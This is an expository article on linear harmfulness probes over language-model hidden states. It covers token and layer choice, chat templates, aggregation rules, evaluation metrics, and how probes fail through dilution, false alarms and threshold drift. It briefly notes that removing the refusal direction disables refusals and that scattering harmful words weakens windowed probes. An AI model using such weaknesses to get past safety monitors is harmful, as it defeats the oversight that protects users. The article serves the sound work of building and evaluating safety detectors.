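# Linear probes on final-token hidden states as detectors of harmful text, and how the choice of token changes the result

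## What a harmfulness probe is and how it is tested

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that takes an internal vector of a language model and returns a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. The language model stays unchanged. Developers use probes to screen what people type into chat systems, and researchers use them to find out what information a model's vectors contain. A common version uses the vector of the text's last token and is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

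A probe needs little extra computation because it uses vectors that the chat model has already produced while processing the message. A separate guard model is a second language model that has to process every message in full. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) attached a six-layer network to a chat model. Although this is fairly large for a probe, it ran in under a millisecond, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical reply.

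### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which revises them. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer's revision. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. It therefore produces 352 hidden states for a prompt of eleven tokens, and the usual probe uses one of them.

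Each layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between positions: for a given token, the model computes a weight for every token within reach and adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the token's own. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, call this the communication between tokens. The feed-forward step that follows works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update as a sum:

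new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, an idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the name reflects how each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. Information added by an early layer can therefore still be readable many layers later, though later additions may obscure it. So the experimenter must choose a layer as well as a token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, mostly use the last layer. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tries every layer on a small validation set and keeps the one that separates the classes best.

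Most chat models are decoder-only. Because these models predict what comes next, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire text. Encoder models such as BERT produce vectors for a text rather than continuing it, and they let every token attend to every other. BERT also adds a special [CLS] token at the front, whose vector is often used to classify the whole text. The token that a study picks to represent a text is called the aggregation token. Other aggregation rules combine the hidden states of many tokens, for instance by averaging them.

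### The chat template

Before a user's message reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library, describes a chat as a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Without the markers that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

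Here is a short prompt in simplified form, counting every word as one token:

| Position | Token | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | |
| 2–8 | How, do, I, kill, a, Python, process | |
| 9 | ? | last instruction token |
| 10 | marker that ends the user's turn | |
| 11 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | final prompt token |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, extracts hidden states at both of these positions. The tokens between them vary by model family. In the format described in Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's models, each turn opens with a marker and the speaker's role and closes with another marker. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction tags, and the closing tag is the final prompt token. *COSMIC* (2025) treats everything after the user's question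 mark as post-instruction tokens, including line breaks and the word "assistant", and searches all of these positions for a useful direction.

"The last token" can mean the last token the user wrote, which differs from prompt to prompt, or, if researchers apply the chat template, a marker that is usually the same every time. Base models, which have had no chat training, have no template, so any comparison that includes them has to use raw text.

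### The linear probe

Write h for the hidden state. The probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as an estimated probability. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, start from exactly this form. With vectors of only two entries, let w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5). Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and σ(s) is about 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 would flag this text and a threshold of 0.9 would let it pass. The sigmoid never changes the order of the scores, so a threshold on the probability is equivalent to some threshold on s itself.

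For Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe has 4,097 parameters. The network that Khatri and colleagues trained on the same model has 12.6 million and is not linear, which matters when someone cites its results as evidence about linear structure. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far along that direction a text's hidden state lies. If harmful and benign prompts separate along w, it is a harmfulness direction for the token and layer that supplied the hidden states.

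The quickest way to find w is to subtract averages. Take the mean hidden state of the harmful examples, m₁, and of the benign examples, m₀, and set

w = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

where the division only scales w to length one. Llorente-Saguer fits such directions from 100 examples of each class. The calculation yields a direction but no cut-off, which the experimenter has to choose separately. Nor does it settle what the direction means. Llorente-Saguer points out that the same arithmetic, applied to the final prompt token, produces the refusal direction, whose removal makes a chat model stop refusing.

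Fisher's linear discriminant adjusts the difference of means, m₁ − m₀, for variation within each class. It takes w proportional to S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), where S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the hidden state varies and how the entries vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S reduces the weight of entries that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to harm. If both classes have the same spread, equal in every direction, then S is a multiple of the identity matrix, and Fisher's discriminant differs from the difference of means only in length. If the spread is uneven, the difference of means can point partly along noisy directions.

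Logistic regression finds w and b together. It minimises the total of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training examples, where p = σ(s) and y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a benign one. Confident mistakes cost the most: a harmful text with p = 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the total, and one with p = 0.9 adds about 0.1. In practice people add a penalty on large weights, and with good reason. Two hundred training examples in a space of 896 dimensions, the size of the smallest models that Llorente-Saguer tests, are so few that a flat boundary can separate them under practically any assignment of labels, random ones included. Without a penalty the weights would then grow without limit. It also follows that perfect separation of the training examples is no evidence of anything, and only texts that the fitting procedure never used can show whether a probe works. The same caution applies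 to the support vector machine that Wang and colleagues train, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

### What the label means

A probe picks up whatever distinction its training labels draw, and people use the word "harmful" for at least three.

A harmful request asks for help in doing harm, however it is worded. *SafeSwitch* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a harmful question about deflating a bus tire and getting away with it with a harmless one about why a needle can deflate a balloon. Toxic wording means insults, slurs or threats. A polite question about making a nerve agent is harmful but contains no toxic words, while an abusive comment may request nothing. The model writes the reply, so whether the reply is harmful depends on the model's behaviour as well as the user's. If the model refuses the question about the bus tire, its reply is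 harmless even though the request was harmful.

Han and colleagues build this last distinction into their detector. They estimate the probability of a harmful reply as a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful instruction) × P(model complies)

with a separate probe for each factor (small multi-layer networks in their case). Splitting the task in two gave an F1 score at least 4% better than a single probe that predicted harmful replies directly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The two factors also behaved differently when the model had already written a few tokens of its answer. Hidden states from those later tokens improved the prediction of compliance and worsened the detection of harmful instructions, so the best token to read depends on which label one wants to predict.

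Published comparisons sometimes mix labels for prompts with labels for replies. Khatri and colleagues report F1 scores of about 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0, two safety datasets. These similar scores measure different abilities because, as they note, BeaverTails tests judgements about replies and AEGIS 2.0 tests judgements about prompts.

### The usual test sets

A handful of public collections recur throughout this literature:

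- AdvBench: 520 blunt harmful instructions, the most common source of harmful training examples.
- HarmBench: a broader benchmark of harmful behaviours, from which Llorente-Saguer takes 200 standard ones.
- SorryBench (also written SORRY-Bench): unsafe instructions sorted into fine-grained categories, designed to test whether a model refuses.
- Alpaca: ordinary instructions of every kind, the usual benign class.
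- XSTest: best known for its 250 hard benign prompts, which are harmless but look harmful, such as a question about killing a Python process.
- WildGuardMix: the collection behind the guard model WildGuard, with labels for both prompts and replies, divided into WildGuardTrain and WildGuardTest.

Pairing AdvBench with Alpaca is convenient but can mislead, because AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts almost never do. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier that checks only for closing punctuation separates the two almost perfectly, and therefore strips the punctuation before extracting hidden states. This step matters especially for a probe on the last instruction token, which would otherwise be a full stop in one class and usually a word in the other.

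An out-of-distribution test guards against some accidents of this kind by using data from sources not used in training. For example, Llorente-Saguer fits on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tests on HarmBench and XSTest as well. A random split of a single pair of datasets doesn't guard against them, because the same accident is present in both the training and test data.

### AUROC and the catch rate at few false alarms

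The most common summary of a detector is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, but a deployed detector also needs a threshold, which has to be strict where nearly all messages are benign. A second measure, TPR at 1% FPR, therefore gives the true-positive rate, or share of harmful examples caught, when the threshold is set so that 1% of benign examples are flagged.

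A detector can have a higher AUROC than another and still catch far fewer harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose two detectors each score 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, which makes 10,000 harmful-benign pairs. Detector A places 90 harmful prompts above every benign one and the other 10 in the middle of the benign group, with 50 benign prompts above them and 50 below. It orders 90 × 100 + 10 × 50 = 9,500 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.95. Detector B places all 100 harmful prompts above 97 of the benign ones, but three benign prompts full of alarming words score highest of all. It orders 100 × 97 = 9,700 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.97. If only one false alarm is allowed, detector A catches 90 harmful prompts and detector B catches none, because any threshold that excludes two of those three benign prompts lies above every harmful one.

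Real detectors show a milder version of this. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, reaches an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR of only 0.304 at 1% FPR. Among the probes, the difference of means averages an AUROC of 0.975 and a TPR of 0.706, while a direction optimised for ranking averages 0.982 and 0.797. The two probes therefore differ by only 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in TPR. TPR at 1% FPR is also less reliable than AUROC here, because the evaluation set has 750 benign prompts and only the seven or eight that score highest determine the threshold.

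A probe's threshold can also become unreliable even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above benign ones about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a linear probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. Raising every score by the same amount would push more benign prompts over the threshold without changing AUROC, and something close to that happened. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparisons where this rate changed by at least a factor of two, AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058.

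New data can cause the same problem as a new model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Llorente-Saguer's probes, by contrast, average an AUROC of at least 0.975 when the benign class is XSTest. The studies use different models and prompts, so their results are not directly comparable, but they need not conflict. A probe may rank nearly every harmful prompt above the harmless ones that sound harmful, yet still flag a third of those harmless prompts if its threshold is too low.

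## Why one token can stand for a whole text, and what it can lose

The last token of a decoder-only model can draw on the entire text, but its hidden state may not summarise that text well. Training pushes this state towards predicting the next token, which may have nothing to do with harm. Attention also divides a fixed total weight among the tokens, so each token gets less on average in a longer text.

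### The causal mask

Attention starts from a relevance score e_ij for each pair of tokens, which determines how much of token j's information goes into token i. In an encoder, the softmax function turns these scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σₖ exp(e_ik)

The weights for token i are positive and add up to 1. A decoder uses the same formula with one change, the causal mask, which sets e_ij to −∞ whenever j comes after i, as Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) set out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. Since exp(−∞) is zero, later tokens get no weight.

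The causal mask limits what each vector can depend on at every layer. Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token. The first layer mixes vectors 1 to t into vector t, which then depends on tokens 1 to t. Later layers mix the same positions, so vector t never depends on a token after position t. The feed-forward steps don't change this because they work on one position at a time. In the notation of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), hₜ depends only on x₁, …, xₜ.

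The hidden state at "kill" in "How do I kill a Python process?" is identical to the one in "How do I kill my neighbour?", so a probe on that token has to give both questions the same score. The hidden states can differ only from the point where the wording diverges.

The first token's hidden state carries no information about the rest of the text, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to later tokens. Under a chat template, every prompt begins with the same marker, so this hidden state is identical for all prompts and a probe can't use it to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) cites the causal mask to justify using the last token, but reports an F1 score of 80.6 for the first token of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 86.3 for the last. If "first token" there means the first position of the input, the score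 can depend only on the prompts' first tokens and the share of prompts that are harmful. A detector that flags every prompt has an F1 score of 80 when two thirds of the prompts are harmful.

An encoder has no causal mask, so [CLS] can represent the whole text even though it comes first. How well it does so depends on how the encoder was trained.

The mask also affects averages. In a decoder text of T tokens, the first token can influence all T hidden states and the last token only one, so an average over positions consists mostly of states computed before the end of the text. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) shows such averages failing on pairs of texts that start alike and differ in important ways at the end. Its remedy is to feed the model the text twice and take the vectors from the second copy, whose tokens can all attend to the complete first copy. *Sequence Repetition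 Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that further copies kept improving the labelling of individual tokens, whereas earlier work on whole-text tasks had found no gain beyond one repetition.

### How much of the text reaches the last token

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different last-token hidden states, so in this sense the last token loses nothing. The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It can't be zero everywhere, because some parameter choices make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token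 where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state, and gradient descent preserves this property. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, none of which found two prompts with the same state.

But this theorem guarantees only that the states differ, not that a weighted sum of their values can show whether a text is harmful. The algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues use to reconstruct a prompt also relies on the hidden states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

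Different states can also be extremely close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares the final state of a sequence with that of the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. It proves that the two states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, the difference approached the limit of numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary prompts are far less repetitive, and in a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

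A second result from Barbero and colleagues applies to any kind of text. It bounds how strongly the last state can respond to token i by a sum over all the routes from i to the last position, where each layer either keeps the information in place or moves it to a later token. Earlier tokens have more routes, and so more chances to affect the last state. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 routes and the last has one. The result is only an upper bound, and its derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input. Combined with a learned preference for recent tokens, however, it would explain why models often retrieve facts from the beginning or end of a long text better than from the middle. The last state may likewise retain less information about a harmful request in the middle of a text.

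Length is a separate problem because the attention weights must sum to 1. Veličković and colleagues show that if all relevance scores lie within a range of width δ, each of n tokens gets a weight between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n. For a fixed δ, every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, they measured an average range of 5.69 across Gemma 2B's attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention step).

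Suppose, for example, that a head gives 20 harmful tokens a relevance score 5.69 higher than all the others. Those tokens get 98.7% of the weight in a 100-token prompt but only 5.6% in a 100,000-token prompt. Some heads can favor tokens more strongly. The widest range in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a gap that large would still give the 20 tokens 99.8% of the weight at 100,000 tokens. The theorem guarantees that attention eventually disperses, but it doesn't show that this happens at the lengths people use.

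*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) reports this problem in retrieval at the scale of a million tokens. One remedy it tests multiplies the relevance scores by a constant times log n, so that a relevant token's advantage grows with the number of competing tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Both remedies change the language model itself, but someone fitting a probe usually has to take the model as it is.

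### What training leaves in the last state

A language model predicts the next token from the last hidden state, so that state needs to contain whatever helps the prediction and can omit the rest. Statisticians call such a summary predictively sufficient, meaning that once you know it, the full text adds nothing to the prediction. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, tested this idea on small transformers trained on random sequences of numbers. A linear probe could recover the statistics that govern the next number, such as the mean of the sequence so far. A probe for the numbers themselves, applied to the state at the tenth position, recovered the tenth perfectly but the other nine only roughly. The state had room for all ten, and by the injectivity theorem it probably distinguished them as well, but not in a form that a linear probe could use.

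Whether a linear probe can find harmfulness in the last state depends partly on whether harmfulness affects what comes next. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) makes this connection precise for text classification. For a film review, the probability that ":)" comes next minus the probability that ":(" does is a linear function of the next-word probabilities, and its sign predicts whether the review is positive. If a linear function of next-word probabilities solves a task well, and the model's prediction loss is within ε of the best possible, then a linear classifier on the model's features can solve the task with an additional error on the order of √ε.

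The weak point is that a review is much more likely to be followed by a word like "The" than by a smiley. Saunshi and colleagues therefore suggest adding "This movie is" at the end, so that the next word has to express a judgement. For harmful requests, a chat template may do something similar, since the token after it begins either an answer or a refusal. Adding a question about harm after the text would do this more directly. If the text simply ends with the last word of the user's message, the next token need not depend on whether the request is harmful.

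Hidden states do contain more than the next prediction needs. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given position:

- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the very next token.
- Pre-caching: later positions attend to this one and use the feature for their own predictions.
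- Circuit sharing: the feature is useful at some other position, and the model applies the same weights everywhere.

In one toy task, the first part of each sequence was random and the second part repeated the most common tokens from the first. A running count of the tokens did not help predict the next token during the random part, yet probes could recover the count there. The probes did substantially worse on models whose training blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing. In a model of the board game Othello, training still contributed more to useful features than to useless ones. Its estimated influence on the representation of a square was 12.1 to 19.1 (95% interval) if the square affected the legal next moves and 4.4 to 10.1 if it did not.

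It is less clear how much pre-caching happens in language. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little of it in small models such as GPT-2, which mostly computed features for predicting the next token that were also useful later. The last token probably carries some trace of harmfulness almost wherever the text ends, and a clearer one where the next token depends on whether the text is harmful.

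There is also direct evidence that models build summaries at particular tokens. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that small models store a passage's sentiment at commas, full stops and emotionally neutral nouns, and that the final token draws on these as well as on the emotional words. Removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced one model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. If harmfulness behaves like sentiment, the last token can contain a summary that the model built at earlier tokens, though other tokens will hold much of the same information.

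### Other ways to combine tokens

Let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be the linear score of token t in a text of T tokens.

| Aggregation rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| First token | s₁ |
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T |
| Maximum | the largest of s₁, …, s_T |
| Softmax-weighted | Σₜ aₜsₜ, with aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/φ) |
| Learned attention | Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ) |
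| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of m consecutive scores |
| Exponential moving average | the largest Eₜ, where Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁ and E₀ = 0 |
| Appended question | the score at the last token of a fixed question placed after the text |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) contains most of these formulas. The softmax-weighted rule lies between the mean and the maximum, because a very large φ makes the weights equal and a φ near zero puts all the weight on the highest score. Learned attention uses one vector, q, to weight the tokens and another, v, to score them. This makes the probe more flexible, but it can also fail in a new way, by giving little weight to a token with a high score. In one of the paper's examples, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes",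 and the probe did not flag the text.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe the moving average and the appended question in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They train an ordinary mean probe and use the moving average only when scoring new texts. They set α = 0.5 and apply a sigmoid to each token's score before averaging. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule with raw scores, as in the table. The question that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues append asks whether the input contains harmful biological information. It keeps the final token the same for every text and makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information there.

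For a linear probe, the mean has a convenient property. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state h̄:

(1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores, and *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) fits a classifier to averaged vectors. Both use the same kind of detector, because a linear probe's average score over the tokens equals its score on their average vector. This is no longer true if each score passes through a sigmoid before averaging.

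The order of pooling and scoring also matters for the maximum. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe has weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = 0. Both tokens score 2, so the maximum score is 2. Taking the larger value in each dimension instead gives the vector (2, 2), which scores 4, although no token in the text has that hidden state. With w = (1, −1), the maximum score is still 2, but the combined vector scores 0. "Max pooling" can mean either calculation. McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum over scores, whereas *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) takes it in each dimension of the hidden states.

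A comparison of rules also has to account for how w was fitted. A direction fitted only to last tokens may give erratic scores at other positions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied such directions to every token and took the maximum, which lowered AUROC by up to 0.10 on a test of truthfulness. This shows that the directions did not transfer, but not how well directions fitted for the maximum would have done.

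### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores +4 at each token and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the mean score is (20 × 4 − 80)/100 = 0. In a 100,000-token prompt, it is (20 × 4 − 99,980)/100,000 = −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a text with no harmful passage. The maximum score is +4 in both prompts.

A third prompt is harmless and 100 tokens long. One alarming word somewhere in the middle scores +4, and the other tokens each score −1. The table compares all three prompts, with φ = 5, a rolling window of 16 tokens and α = 0.5.

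| Rule | Harmful, 100 tokens | Harmful, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, one alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | −0.999 | −0.95 |
| Softmax-weighted | 1.02 | −0.997 | −0.87 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.69 |
| Exponential moving average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With the mean, the long harmful prompt scores below the harmless one, so any threshold that flags the harmful prompt also flags the harmless one. The softmax-weighted rule has the same problem at this setting, and the maximum can't separate the two prompts. Rolling means and the moving average classify all three prompts correctly, but the example suits them because the harmful tokens are adjacent and the alarming word stands alone. A harmless paragraph from a virology textbook might contain 20 alarming tokens in a row, and these rules could flag it.

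Taking the maximum score over all tokens makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum exceeds it in about 1% of harmless 100-token texts and almost every harmless text of 100,000 tokens. Real scores are not independent, but false alarms still become more likely with length, so a threshold that suits short prompts may be far too low for long ones.

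In practice, a single word can trigger a probe, even one that doesn't use a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues' learned-attention probe classified a message as high-stakes when it described someone collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not after they deleted "emergency". In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute false alarms on harmless scientific text to softmax and maximum rules, because under both a few tokens can determine the result. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. This requires more evidence than a single window does, though perhaps less than it seems to, because neighbouring windows overlap and one word can raise all eight scores. Their method also penalises uneven scores in harmless training texts.

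The table has no row for the last token because its score can't be determined from the other tokens' scores. It depends on how much information from the harmful passage the model's attention has moved to the last token. In the earlier calculation, that passage received anywhere from 5.6% to 99.8% of a head's attention weight at 100,000 tokens.

### What the theory predicts

A probe on the last token should work best on short prompts where harm depends on how the words combine, such as killing a process versus killing a neighbour. It should work better when the last token comes from a chat template or an appended question than when it is the end of the user's own words. Its advantage should shrink as the text gets longer, especially if the harmful part is in the middle.

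The mean should work best when most of the text contains evidence of harm, as in a long conversation about a single harmful project. The last hidden state may mostly reflect the latest sentence, and averaging reduces that sentence's influence. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) reports that average and maximum scores stay stable through a text while last-token scores do not. If the mean matched the maximum on short harmful passages in very long documents, either the argument that averaging dilutes such passages would be wrong, or the passages would have to be changing the scores of many later tokens.

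The maximum should catch the most in those long documents, but it should also raise the most false alarms on long harmless texts full of technical vocabulary. Rolling means and moving averages should keep most of the maximum's sensitivity with fewer false alarms, as long as the harmful words are close together. If an attacker scatters them through the text, that benefit should mostly disappear.

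## Encoder models: the [CLS] token against the average of all tokens

An encoder's [CLS] token can attend to the whole text, but it summarises the text well only if the encoder is trained to make it do so. In a frozen encoder, whose weights are unchanged since pretraining, the average of all tokens usually works at least as well as [CLS]. The difference nearly disappears after fine-tuning, which means training the encoder's weights further on labelled examples. Most of the evidence comes from general language tasks, because direct comparisons on toxic text are hard to find.

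### What [CLS] learns

BERT was trained on two tasks at once. In masked language modelling, the model fills in hidden words. In next-sentence prediction, it receives two passages and predicts from the [CLS] vector whether the second followed the first in the original document. That vector therefore has to contain information that helps with this prediction, such as topic and continuity. Knowing whether a passage is insulting mostly does not help.

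RoBERTa, a later model built on BERT's design, omits next-sentence prediction from pretraining. Du, Ott and colleagues (2020) remark in *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference* that this leaves [CLS] mostly unused. The remaining task is to predict masked words, and no later layer uses the last-layer vector at the first position. Pretraining therefore does not specifically train RoBERTa's final [CLS] vector to summarise the text.

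Fine-tuning supplies a reason. Developers place a new classification layer on top of the [CLS] vector and train it together with the encoder. Let θ stand for the encoder's weights, h_θ(x) for the vector it produces for text x, and ℓ for the loss. A linear probe and a fine-tuned linear classifier minimise the same sum:

Σ ℓ(w·h_θ(x) + b, y)

Training a probe adjusts only w and b, so it has to find a useful direction in the encoder's existing vectors. Fine-tuning also adjusts θ, which changes the information that the [CLS] vector takes from the other tokens.

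### Comparisons on frozen encoders

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison in *Universal Text Representation from BERT*. They trained logistic regression on frozen BERT vectors for a range of sentence tasks, using [CLS], the mean, the maximum in each dimension, or [SEP], the marker that closes the text. They expressed each result as a percentage of the best result from any model in the study on that task, then averaged over layers. The mean scored 88.0, the maximum 78.3, [CLS] 68.6 and [SEP] 61.6. The final position therefore gave the worst results in BERT, although it has a special advantage in a decoder.

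The gap between the mean and [CLS] was widest on judging whether two sentences have similar meanings (84.5 against 34.1). It was much smaller on text classification (95.4 against 90.7), which is closer to toxicity detection. Averaging over layers also puts [CLS] at a disadvantage, because its vectors in the lowest layers have had few attention steps to gather information.

Du and colleagues tested 14 tasks using only the last layer of a large RoBERTa model. Their classifier was a small two-layer network rather than a linear probe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

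| Task type | [CLS] | Mean | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 80.8 | 80.3 | 86.1 |
| Document topic | 94.9 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 69.1 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Paraphrase | 68.2 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Whether one text implies another | 58.8 | 63.0 | 72.7 |
| All 14 tasks | 75.5 | 77.7 | 83.3 |

The mean's overall lead comes from the grammar and sentence-pair tasks. On sentiment, probably the listed task most similar to toxicity detection, [CLS] is slightly ahead. Among the sentiment datasets, the mean scored 4.1 points higher on SST-2, which contains short excerpts from film reviews, while [CLS] scored 0.9 to 2.1 points higher on all five datasets of full reviews. This is consistent with the argument that averaging dilutes evidence in longer texts, although the datasets differ in more than length.

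Learned attention beat both [CLS] and a plain average (mean pooling) by a wide margin, so the frozen token vectors contained useful information that the classifier could not get from either. This advantage may disappear when the encoder is also trained. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a Google model that turns texts into vectors, reports that mean pooling beat learned attention, even though learned attention adds parameters. It cites a similar result for encoder-based classifiers.

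Two further studies used tasks about sentence structure. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to detect swapped neighbouring words, out-of-place words and clauses in the wrong order. The mean generally beat [CLS] in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that is also trained on a sentence-level task. On clause order, RoBERTa had by far the weakest [CLS] result of the three models but the best mean result, so the information was evidently in tokens other than the first. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the weak [CLS] result to RoBERTa's lack of a sentence-level training task.

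Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, compared probes on the [CLS] token with probes on the average of all tokens at every layer of BERT. The average's accuracy was higher by as much as 0.31 on sentence length, about the same on verb tense, and lower by up to 0.04 on clause order in the upper layers. In the clause-order task, the probe must detect whether the clauses of a sentence such as "the glass broke and I cut myself" have been swapped. Swapping them changed the vector of "and" or "but" considerably and the other vectors hardly at all, so averaging would dilute the evidence. This could explain why the average did worse on this task, as could BERT's next-sentence training, which may have made the [CLS] token sensitive to the order of events.

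### What an average loses

Averaging discards information about how the token vectors are spread out. A text with token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has the same average as one with (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a classifier that sees only the average cannot distinguish them. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this loss in modern text encoders. According to them, the encoders are robust because the token vectors within each text lie close together, which leaves little spread to lose.

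*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) uses [CLS] instead of the average of all tokens because the averaged vectors varied very little from text to text, which distorted the quantity it estimates. The paper attributes the low variance to common words that appear in almost every text. A linear probe can compensate for small differences with larger weights, but averaging is a problem if it shrinks the difference between toxic and harmless texts more than it shrinks the irrelevant variation.

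### How fine-tuning changes [CLS]

Du and colleagues also trained the encoder on 13 of their tasks, froze it, and fitted a new classifier for the remaining one. Average accuracy with [CLS] rose from 75.5% to 85.9%, and the advantage of averaging all tokens shrank from 2.2 points to 0.1. When they also trained the encoder on the target task, accuracy reached 89.3%, close to the 90.5% from fine-tuning a separate encoder for each task.

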